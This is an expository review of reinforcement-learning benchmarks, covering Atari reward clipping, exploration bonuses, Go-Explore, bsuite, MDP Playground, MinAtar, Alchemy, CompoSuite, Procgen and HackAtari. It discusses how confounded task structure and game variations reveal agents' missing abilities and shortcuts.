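Most Atari agents since DQN have clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which changes which rewards are worth pursuing but not how often reward arrives. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, and both become 1. An agent that must choose between three dots and a cherry would score more points with the cherry (100 against 30) but earn more clipped reward with the dots (3 against 1). *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the agent then maximises how often it gets reward instead of how much. Because clipping hides the size of each reward, Castro describes the reward as partially observable.

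Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, continually rescales the network's prediction targets so that the same settings can suit games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that an agent trained with clipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the same agent with Pop-Art and unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

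*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows how much an ordinary agent can depend on reward clipping. A single network trained on all 57 games reached a median human-normalised score of about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without. Adding Pop-Art raised these scores to 110% with clipping and 101% without.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) offers a partial defence of clipping: collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many Atari games. But that makes clipping a piece of knowledge about Atari, and it could mislead an agent in a task where one large reward matters more than many small ones. Many later agents, including Agent57, use a method from *Observe and Look Further* (2018) that compresses the estimates of future reward with a function close to

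$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right).$$

An estimate of 10 points becomes 2.3 and one of 100 becomes 9.0, so the agent can still tell them apart.

### Exploration bonuses beyond Montezuma's Revenge

A common response to hard exploration is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent learns from $r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state the agent has visited $n$ times, but in Atari almost every screen is new, so most counts would be zero.

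Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates the probability $\rho$ of the current screen, then learns from that screen and gives a new estimate, $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For example, if the probability rises from 3/99 to 4/100, the pseudo-count is 3, as if the agent had already seen the screen three times. With this bonus, the DQN agent reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge instead of two and averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames.

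Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested whether such gains carried over to other games. They added four kinds of bonus to the same Rainbow agent, tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge and trained each version five times with sticky actions. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts. Another, RND, trains a network to imitate a fixed random one and pays the agent for screens on which the imitation is poor. After 50 million frames, the average scores on the seven hard games with sparse reward were as follows, alongside the human reference:

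| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-count (CTS) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −4 | −4 | −14 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,187 |

By 200 million frames, RND and both pseudo-count methods had reached about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. On the other six games, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the exploration bonuses and ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others. Tuning two of the methods on five easier games did not change this, and neither did training for a billion frames, although RND continued to improve on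 Montezuma's Revenge.

One possible explanation is that Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus for returning to it. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), suggests that progress on the hard games may have come from better credit assignment.

The result applies only to these bonuses on one learner. Agent57 combines RND with a second bonus for novelty within an episode and passed the human score on all seven games, though with far more training. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another weakness of existing methods: they give an agent no reason to be optimistic about a state it has not yet visited.

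### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods explore badly because agents lose track of promising places, or take so many random actions on the way back that they never arrive. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached. It treats screens that look alike when shrunk and simplified as the same place, or *cell*. It then repeats these steps:

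1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Restore the emulator to the state saved there.
3. Explore with random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Save any new cells, and replace the route to a known cell if the new route is better.

Lock shows why restoring states helps so much. An agent that can return to the furthest point it has reached needs two attempts per step on average. For $N = 20$, it needs about 40 single-step attempts instead of a million full episodes.

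The search produces fixed lists of actions, like those of the Brute. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the lists as demonstrations to train a network that could cope with sticky actions. The trained networks scored as follows:

| Game | Go-Explore | Previous best | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
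| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

When the cells also recorded the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* had reported an average of over 650,000 for the first version with such knowledge.

An ordinary player can't restore a saved state, so these scores come from an easier exploration problem than the one other agents face. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version without saved states, which trains a network to return to a chosen cell by following the best known route. With the same extra knowledge about the games, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, compared with 1,731,645 and 102,571 for the version that restores states.

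The gap somewhat overstates the value of saved states, because the version without them was still improving its scores when training stopped. That version far exceeded the human scores, so remembering places and returning to them helps even when the agent has to play its way back. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested it on only two games, and only with cells designed for those games.

### Deep Sea

Researchers have also built tasks whose exploration difficulty they can set directly. The best known is Deep Sea, from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. It earns 1 point only if it goes right every time, so a random player succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, as in Lock.

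Deep Sea also penalizes each move right by $0.01/N$, so an agent that has not found the treasure learns to go left, as *ISL* (2019) describes. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, which, according to *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), rules out the shortcut of always choosing the same action.

In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a basic agent could not get past a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. An agent designed to seek out what it was uncertain about solved a depth of 250 within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. Random play would have needed about $10^{75}$ episodes to solve that depth.

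Increasing $N$ also lengthens the delay and adds states, so it doesn't vary sparsity alone. A useful control would be a grid of the same size in which both actions move right, which is Walk in another form. An agent that solved this version but failed the standard one would be struggling with exploration rather than with late reward.

Success in Deep Sea may not carry over to richer environments. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which includes the task, uses grids of up to 50 by 50, or 2,500 cells, and the agent always observes exactly which cell it is in. This makes counting visits easy, whereas an Atari agent first has to decide which screens count as the same place. An agent in Deep Sea also gains nothing by applying what it learned in one cell to another, because the effect of each action is set at random in each cell. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has learned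 to get past one obstacle can use the skill again. When Ecoffet and colleagues let their trained network choose the exploratory actions, it eventually discovered over four times as many cells as random actions did.

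## Confounded task structure: why a score does not say which ability is missing

Exploration bonuses helped Rainbow on Montezuma's Revenge and hardly anywhere else. On the other games, the bonuses may have failed to improve exploration, or poor exploration may not have been what held the agent back. Atari scores don't show which explanation is correct. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem and adds that each experiment of this kind may take days and cost thousands of dollars.

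Two abilities are *confounded* in a benchmark when no two of its tasks require different amounts of one ability but the same amount of the other. Suppose a benchmark has an easy task that needs neither exploration nor memory and a hard task that needs both. An agent that explores well but can't remember will get the same results as one that remembers well but can't explore, because both will pass the easy task and fail the hard one. A third task that needed only exploration would distinguish them.

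Finer-grained scores don't solve the problem. If an agent has to find a key and then remember where the door was, and the two steps succeed independently, its success rate is

$$p = p_{\text{explore}} \times p_{\text{remember}}.$$

A rate of 10% could mean 20% for exploration and 50% for memory, or the reverse.

In Atari, several demands tend to rise together:

| Game | Perception | Exploration | Memory | Planning |
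|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Two paddles and a ball | Every rally ends in a point | Where the ball just was | Until the ball comes back |
| Seaquest | Submarines, fish, divers, bullets and an oxygen gauge | Shooting brings points early, but surfacing for air brings none at first | Recent movement | Collecting divers and surfacing in time |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24 rooms on the first level, with ladders, keys, doors and creatures | No reward until the agent has passed several dangers | Possibly which rooms it has emptied | Fetching a key and returning to a door |

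Pong and Montezuma's Revenge differ in every column, so an agent that fails only the second could be weak in any of the four. These entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured the demands. Some pairs of games may differ mainly in one respect, as Alien and Ms. Pac-Man do in their graphics, but we don't know how much harder one is to see than the other. Forager allows a cleaner comparison. When Tang and colleagues changed the field of view, algorithms went from performing well to failing.

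### What the games have in common

Scores are also ambiguous when researchers want an agent to use what it learned in one game to learn another. If an agent that has mastered Pong learns Breakout no faster than an untrained agent, it may have failed to reuse what it learned, or little of what it learned may apply to Breakout.

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Alchemy* that researchers have grouped Atari games into a family of tasks without a clear account of their underlying structure. Researchers have little beyond intuition to judge whether practice on some of the games should help with the rest, and they cannot calculate how well an ideal learner would do. Lee and colleagues' multi-game network adapted quickly to a few games it had not seen, so something carried over, but the result doesn't show what it was or how much more a better learner could have carried over.

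### One ability per experiment

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* presents bsuite, a collection of small experiments that test abilities separately. Each experiment should target one issue, exclude other difficulties and come in a range of sizes. It fixes the tasks, the amount of training and how the results are converted into a score between 0 and 1.

The memory experiment closely resembles the passive T-maze. The agent sees a signal on the first step and has to match it with its last action, on step $N$. A random player is right half the time, so exploration is easy, and the reward immediately follows the action that earns it. The experiment varies only $N$, from 1 to 100.

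DQN and a variant called Bootstrapped DQN, neither of which had a working memory, learned nothing beyond $N = 1$. A2C, an agent with a recurrent network, did well up to $N = 30$ but was essentially random beyond that, because its training carried learning signals back through only 30 steps. In Deep Sea, the exploration test described earlier, only Bootstrapped DQN did well of the three. A2C therefore lacked deep exploration and Bootstrapped DQN lacked memory, but if both failed at Montezuma's Revenge, their scores might look the same.

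Other experiments in the collection isolate individual abilities less well. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* lists basic competence, credit assignment and generalisation as the issues in its pole-balancing task, so a failure there still has several possible explanations.

### Independent settings

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, object that bsuite's tasks don't let researchers control each difficulty separately. Their software instead generates small artificial tasks from settings such as the delay before a reward, the length of the state sequence that earns it, the share of sequences that are rewarded, the amount of noise, and whether the agent receives irrelevant information.

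Their standard task has eight states, two of which end the episode. The other six allow $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ sequences of three different states, so a reward density of 0.25 means 30 of these sequences are rewarded. A researcher can lengthen the delay without changing which sequences are rewarded.

In one experiment, the agent saw each state as a picture of a polygon. Shifting the polygon hurt learning more than resizing, rotating or flipping it, which surprised Rajan and colleagues because image-processing networks are supposed to cope well with shifts. DQN improved when they allowed fewer positions, which suggests that the number of possible pictures was a large part of the problem. They say that in a more complex setting they would easily have attributed some of these results to luck.

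The picture tasks also exposed a bug. Rainbow did poorly where DQN did well, and Rajan and colleagues traced the difference to a broken component in one software library's version of Rainbow. A low Atari score from the same program could have been mistaken for a weakness of the algorithm. Checks like this are quick, since a DQN run took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, compared with four days of processor time for a run on Atari.

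Rajan and colleagues can add the same difficulties to existing games. Extra delay made Q\*bert harder for DQN, but results from complex games were noisier because those games already contain these difficulties in varying amounts.

Even when a task's settings can be changed independently, changing one may test more than one ability. With a sequence of length $n$ and a delay of $d$, an agent needs its last $n + d$ observations and actions to choose optimally. Raising the delay from 1 to 5 in the task above therefore also raises the memory requirement from 4 steps to 8, so a drop in score could come from poor credit assignment or from poor memory. Training a second agent that receives the last eight steps as input would help to separate these two causes.

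### Making Atari easier to see

*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) divides the challenge of Atari games into extracting useful information from pixels and learning how to act on it. To focus on the second, Young and Tian rebuilt Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent receives a separate layer for each kind of object, such as the ball or the bricks, with a 1 in every square the object occupies.

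Because the games were smaller, Young and Tian could train each agent 30 times per game and try many learning rates. DQN did significantly worse in all five games when it could not replay stored experience. They also tested an actor-critic agent with eligibility traces, which give earlier actions part of the credit for a reward. The traces helped most in Seaquest. Since all the agents received the same ready-made layers, differences in how well they picked out objects are unlikely to explain these results.

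Comparing a MinAtar game with its original is less informative, because Young and Tian simplified more than perception. They cut the number of actions from 18 to 6, made nearly all rewards 0 or 1, made the direction of movement visible in a single frame, gave the player one life and removed the bunkers from Space Invaders. An agent that does well in MinAtar's Seaquest and badly in the original may be struggling with any of the differences between the two versions.

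In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) change the agent's input without changing the game. Their software lists the objects in the game with their types, positions, sizes and colours, usually by decoding the console's memory. They trained PPO agents on eight games using only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. These agents did at least as well as PPO agents trained on pixels.

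Such a comparison keeps the rules and rewards fixed. If an agent failed at Montezuma's Revenge both from pixels and from a complete list of objects, finding the objects could not be its only problem. But the two versions of PPO also had different networks, and the lists can be incomplete. For example, the console's memory does not encode the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so the list gives an agent the ghosts' positions, but the agent has to learn where the walls are.

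Researchers can also use the lists to test perception without playing. On seven games, two neural networks that discover objects by themselves averaged detection scores of 31% and 77%, while decoding the memory scored 94%. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that recognising objects made of so few pixels is still hard for such networks.

### Alchemy: a known structure to discover

Alchemy, a 3D video game from DeepMind, addresses the problem of what an agent should carry from one task to the next. The agent has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent collects the points by dropping the stone into the cauldron. Each trial lasts 60 seconds, and an episode consists of ten trials, each with new stones and potions.

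The effects of the potions and the values of the stones make up a hidden *chemistry*, which stays the same for all ten trials. The next episode has a new one, drawn from 167,424 possibilities by a known procedure. Some rules hold in every chemistry:

- The eight possible stones correspond to the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along its edges.
- Potions of one colour always push in the same direction.
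- Colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green.
- Some edges may be missing, so a stone may have to lose value before it can gain more.

An agent that has learned these rules can learn a lot from one experiment. If a red potion makes a small stone large, red should enlarge other small stones and green should shrink large ones, unless the relevant edge is missing. The designers know that an agent should learn this from earlier episodes because they wrote the procedure.

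They could therefore also build an *ideal observer*, a program that knows the procedure but not the current chemistry. After seeing the results $h$ of its experiments so far, it updates its belief in each chemistry $c$ by Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid h) \propto p(c)\,p(h \mid c),$$

which rules out every chemistry that contradicts the results. It then searches the available actions for those with the highest expected reward by the end of the trial. Planning for the whole episode would take too much computation, so its score is not strictly the maximum. It is probably close, because an "oracle" that is told the chemistry scores only four points more.

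Wang and colleagues trained two strong agents, IMPALA and VMPO, for 20 billion steps each. The lower reference is a program that dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points, then starts on another. The last column gives the share of the gap between this program and the ideal observer that each player closed:

| Player | Average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random potions | 145.7 | 0% |
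| IMPALA | 140.2 | −4% |
| VMPO | 156.2 | 8% |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 | 7% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |

The symbolic version lists the features of the stones and potions and lets the agent choose a stone and a potion directly, so the agent doesn't have to interpret images or move a hand. VMPO did no better on this version, so neither vision nor movement explains its failure. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, but VMPO did not. VMPO's actions had produced enough evidence to work out the chemistry, but the agent didn't use it.

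When Wang and colleagues then gave VMPO the chemistry in the symbolic version, its score came close to the ideal observer's, so it could act on the information once it had it. In the 3D version, the same information helped much less until they also gave the agent the symbolic description of the stones and potions. They concluded that VMPO had trouble connecting the chemistry with its visual input. In the symbolic version, training VMPO to predict features of the stones and potions as a side task also brought it near the ideal score, without any extra information during the test.

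A later experiment showed that the format of the observations and actions was another obstacle. In the symbolic version, an agent chooses a potion by its numbered slot, and the colour in a slot changes between trials. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, let the agent choose a colour instead, told it how many potions of each colour were left and penalised wasted moves. Their small agent, trained on a single graphics processor, scored 272.85, about 92% of the way to the ideal observer's score. Restoring the original observations lowered this to 243.83, and restoring the original actions as well lowered it to 156.34, almost exactly VMPO's score.

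The difficulty seems to lie in working out the chemistry through the slots. The chemistries were equally complicated throughout, so the low scores in the original version do not show that agents can't learn this kind of structure. The slots alone don't explain the scores either, since VMPO handled the slots well when it knew the chemistry. Without the penalties, the small agent scored 236.06 even with the easier format, which AlKhamissi and colleagues take as a sign that exploration is also a bottleneck. Alchemy was built to isolate one ability, but its designers missed a confound in how agents chose potions.

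### CompoSuite: held-out combinations

CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot tasks, uses another kind of known structure. Each task combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacle options (including none) and one of four goals. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) lists the objects as a box, a dumbbell, a plate and a hollow box, and the goals as moving the object to a set place, pushing it, putting it on a shelf or putting it in a bin.

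Each task combines one of four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four goals, which gives $4^4 = 256$ tasks. For each of these components, 384 pairs of tasks differ only in that component, so the benchmark contains the controlled comparisons that Atari lacks. Rewards for each stage of a task keep exploration from becoming the main difficulty.

The test measures whether an agent can handle combinations of components it has never practised. For example, it might learn to shelve a plate with one arm and push a box with another, then have to shelve the plate with the second arm. The agent is told which four components it faces, so in principle it needs no further training.

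CompoSuite compares an ordinary network shared by all tasks with a modular one that has a separate part for each arm, object, obstacle and goal. After training on 224 tasks, the modular network succeeded in 88% of attempts at unseen tasks, and the ordinary network in 41%. After training on only 56 tasks, the modular network succeeded in 8% and the ordinary network in 18%. The modular design helped only when the agent had seen most of the combinations.

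In a harder test, training included just one task with the goal of moving an object to a set place. On the other tasks with that goal, the ordinary network succeeded 30% of the time with the arm it had used in that one task and 3% with the other arms. This gap shows that what the network had learned about the goal was mostly tied to one arm. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar limit in agents that learn from recorded data. The agents learned the training tasks to some extent but failed to generalise to unseen ones.

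### Testing abilities separately and together

An agent could pass a separate test for each ability and still be unable to use the abilities together. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that evaluating properties separately does not establish that they coexist in one agent. The Alchemy results support this concern. VMPO could use the chemistry when the stones and potions were presented as symbols, and it had mastered the basic mechanics of the 3D game, but it did much worse when it had to use the chemistry in 3D.

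Research on language models provides similar evidence. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single operations with training on tasks that combine them, using exercises on data structures such as arrays and search trees. Practising the operations separately was not enough for the models to learn to combine them. The experiment is about how to train a model, but it gives a reason to doubt that success on the parts of a task predicts success on the whole task.

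This is an argument for keeping complex benchmarks, and the people who build simple ones mostly agree. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* describes its experiments as a complement to benchmarks like Atari, which require many abilities at once. Young and Tian also want researchers to keep broad tests. Rajan and colleagues warn that their small tasks support only high-level conclusions and may miss finer differences between agents. But some of those conclusions carry over to more complex tasks. After finding that the duration of each action mattered in a simple movement task, Rajan's team adjusted it in simulated robot tasks and in some cases doubled performance.

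*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) distinguishes competitive testing, which shows which algorithm did best, from scientific testing, which investigates why. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, reports that about 35% of the papers it surveyed included scientific tests but gave them less emphasis than benchmark results.

Researchers can also test directly whether an agent has trouble combining abilities. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task that needs only memory and 90% of the time on one that needs only exploration. If the two difficulties don't interact, it should succeed about 81% of the time on a task that needs both in the same amounts. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, it has trouble combining them. Montezuma's Revenge gives only a combined score, without separate scores for each ability, so a low score doesn't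 show whether the agent lacks one ability or has trouble combining them.

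## Adaptation: what happens when a familiar game changes

Nearly all the Atari scores discussed so far come from the game on which the agent trained. Suppose an agent has mastered Breakout and someone then halves the width of the paddle. Researchers could run three different tests:

- *Zero-shot generalisation:* how well the agent plays the altered game at once, with no further learning.
- *Adaptation:* how much the agent improves as it plays the altered game.
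- *Learning from scratch:* how quickly a new agent, with no experience of Breakout, learns the altered game.

Let $J_{\text{trained}}(n)$ be the score that an agent trained on the original game gets on the altered one after $n$ steps of practice there, and $J_{\text{new}}(n)$ the score of an agent that started with random weights. Zero-shot performance is $J_{\text{trained}}(0)$ and adaptation is $J_{\text{trained}}(n) - J_{\text{trained}}(0)$. The difference

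$$J_{\text{trained}}(n) - J_{\text{new}}(n)$$

shows whether knowing the original game helped. If the trained agent goes from 5 points to 60 after a million steps and the new agent also reaches 60, the trained agent has adapted but its earlier experience was worth nothing. If the new agent reaches 80, that experience got in the way.

The standard Atari procedure includes no altered game, so it can't measure zero-shot generalisation or adaptation. Atari 100K measures learning from scratch.

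### Early tests: other modes and generated levels

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used the console's mode and difficulty switches to alter games. They trained DQN on the default settings of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders, then ran it on other settings of the same game. In a busier mode of Freeway, the trained agent almost never got its chicken across the road.

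They then trained DQN with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helped in some modes, but zero-shot scores remained poor. With further training, however, the regularised networks learned a new mode considerably faster than networks that started from scratch. A network that scores poorly zero-shot can therefore still have learned something that helps it adapt.

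*Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended this by training agents on several variants of a game before testing them on others. For the same total amount of training, agents that had seen more variants generalised better.

Atari games have only a few modes, so other researchers wrote games with an almost unlimited supply of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, 16 games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. Agents train on a fixed number of levels and are then tested on new ones.

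Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. With small training sets, agents did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, larger training sets eventually improved scores on the training levels too. An Atari agent typically trains on one fixed version of its game, so it may well show a similar gap between that version and new ones.

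Generated levels only discourage an agent from relying on features that vary between levels. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player runs to the right to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had seen thousands of different levels, but going to the end and getting the coin had required the same actions in all of them.

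### HackAtari and the Pong shortcut

When an agent does badly in a harder game, the extra difficulty may be the cause. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore tested agents mainly on changes that should make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder. If an agent still fails, they argue, it probably never learned the skills the game was supposed to require.

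The HackAtari software offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari modifies them by changing values in the console's memory while they run. It can recolour objects, move them, remove enemies or stop traffic.

The clearest example is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents learn to use this cue to position their own paddle. Diagrams of which parts of the screen influence the network had not exposed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays properly.

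The LazyEnemy variation breaks the link between the opponent and the ball:

1. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to tell which way it is going.
2. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still.
3. The ball and the agent's own paddle work as before.

A player who watches the ball should find this no harder. But PPO's average score fell from 18 to −15 and DQN's fell from 19 to −15, both close to the −20.6 of random play.

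Delfosse and colleagues tested six agents that learn from pixels, most of them trained by other researchers. Training lasted 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions, and learning was switched off for the tests. The table compares three of these agents with people on eight of the games, giving the score on the original game and then on the variation:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
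|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix: different character and objects | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Boxing: player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
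| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong: LazyEnemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

Across 17 games and 32 variations, the interquartile mean of the human-normalised score fell by 1.0 to 1.4 for five of the six agents. IMPALA's score fell by only 0.5 and stayed above the human tester's level on average. IMPALA had a more complex network than the other agents and collected experience differently, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made it more robust.

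Agents scored higher after some changes. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000. But moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, which a person might not notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

### The comparison with people

To check that the variations were no harder than the original games, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games, with one variation of each. They kept 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. They received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores.

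Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more on Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned routes that didn't suit the new maze.

The study is good evidence that most of the variations are playable, but weaker evidence that people generalise zero-shot. The players could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents could not. Everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour with the original. No group played the original twice for comparison, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The averages are also uncertain because only eight or nine people played each game. In Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval for the variation runs from 1,369 to 15,306 points.

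The human players had also read a description of the game's objective and scoring, which the agents had to infer from reward. This matters in Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey but can also earn points by punching monkeys. The agents had learned to go after the monkeys, so without them they could not earn points in the way they knew, while the human players could just climb to the joey.

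Delfosse and colleagues report the results as a relative change in performance,

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(S_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

where $S$ is a player's score and $R$ a random player's, each on the modified or original game. In Pong, the change is −85% for PPO and +55% for people. People started so close to random play, however, that a gain of three points counts as 55%. PPO started near the maximum of 21 and could have gained at most 8%. In absolute terms, people averaged −12.2 in the LazyEnemy version, only slightly better than PPO and well below IMPALA.

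### Shortcut or unfamiliar input?

A large drop in score doesn't by itself show that an agent used a shortcut. In Boxing, all six pixel-based agents scored about zero or below when their own fighter was changed to red. Even an agent that understood boxing perfectly would fail if its network no longer recognised its fighter. The cause seems to be unfamiliar input, which is a serious weakness but a different one from relying on a shortcut, such as playing Pong by watching the wrong paddle.

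Delfosse and colleagues have some evidence that separates the two explanations. They also used PPO to train agents that receive objects instead of ordinary pictures. One of these agents, which gets a layered picture of the objects, scored 97 in ordinary Boxing and 96 when its fighter was red. In Breakout, its score went from 371 to 390 when the paddle and ball changed colour. The pixel-based agent played under the same rules and also learned by PPO, so its collapse in these games probably came from how it processed the picture.

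Changes to a game's behaviour were harder for the object-based agents. One of them receives only a list of objects and their positions, so the objects' appearance could not affect it. Its score still fell from 19 to −20 in LazyEnemy Pong and from 31 to 0 in Freeway with stationary cars. The agent with the layered picture fell only from 19 to 17 in LazyEnemy Pong, so not every agent trained on Pong comes to depend on the opponent.

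A small drop in score is only informative if the agent could play the original game, and some of the object-based agents had low scores to begin with. SCoBots, which use decision trees, had the smallest overall drop, but in Kangaroo they scored zero on both the original game and the variation.

Even the agent with the object list might fail for reasons other than the shortcut. It had never met an opponent that stood still while the ball approached, and a network can behave erratically when it receives an unfamiliar combination of positions. Several controls would help to tell these explanations apart:

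- *Change something irrelevant.* If an equally unfamiliar change to a part of the game that doesn't matter causes the same drop, general brittleness is the likelier cause.
- *Look at the direction of the mistakes.* If the agent reads the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should go where the stationary opponent suggests the ball is. If it is merely confused, its mistakes should follow no such pattern.
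- *Train a new agent on the variation.* If it succeeds, the variation is playable with that network and learning method.
- *Make the cue unreliable during training.* If an agent trained with an opponent that sometimes stands still can play both versions, the original training probably failed to give the agent a reason to watch the ball.

In Seaquest and Kangaroo, it may be unfair to call the agent's behavior a shortcut. An agent that shoots submarines or punches monkeys for points is pursuing the reward it was given. Its failure on the variation shows that its goal differs from the one people see in the game. Removing that difference would require changing the reward as well as more varied training.

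### JAXtari: games that researchers can rewrite

HackAtari changes a game through its memory, so it can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but it can't move the ladders because their positions are not stored there. In JAXtari, published in October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the games in Python using JAX, a library that runs programs on graphics processors. With a few lines of code, researchers can now move the ladders, replace coconuts with fireballs or turn a bonus into a penalty.

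A rewritten game might differ from the original in unintended ways. To reduce this risk, Delfosse and colleagues had language models extract the rules from the game manuals and compare them with the new code. People then checked the results and played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, for instance, the player builds an igloo from blocks of ice and normally loses a block for reversing the direction of an ice floe. The model flagged code that removed this penalty once the igloo was finished, and a person confirmed that the original game behaves the same way.

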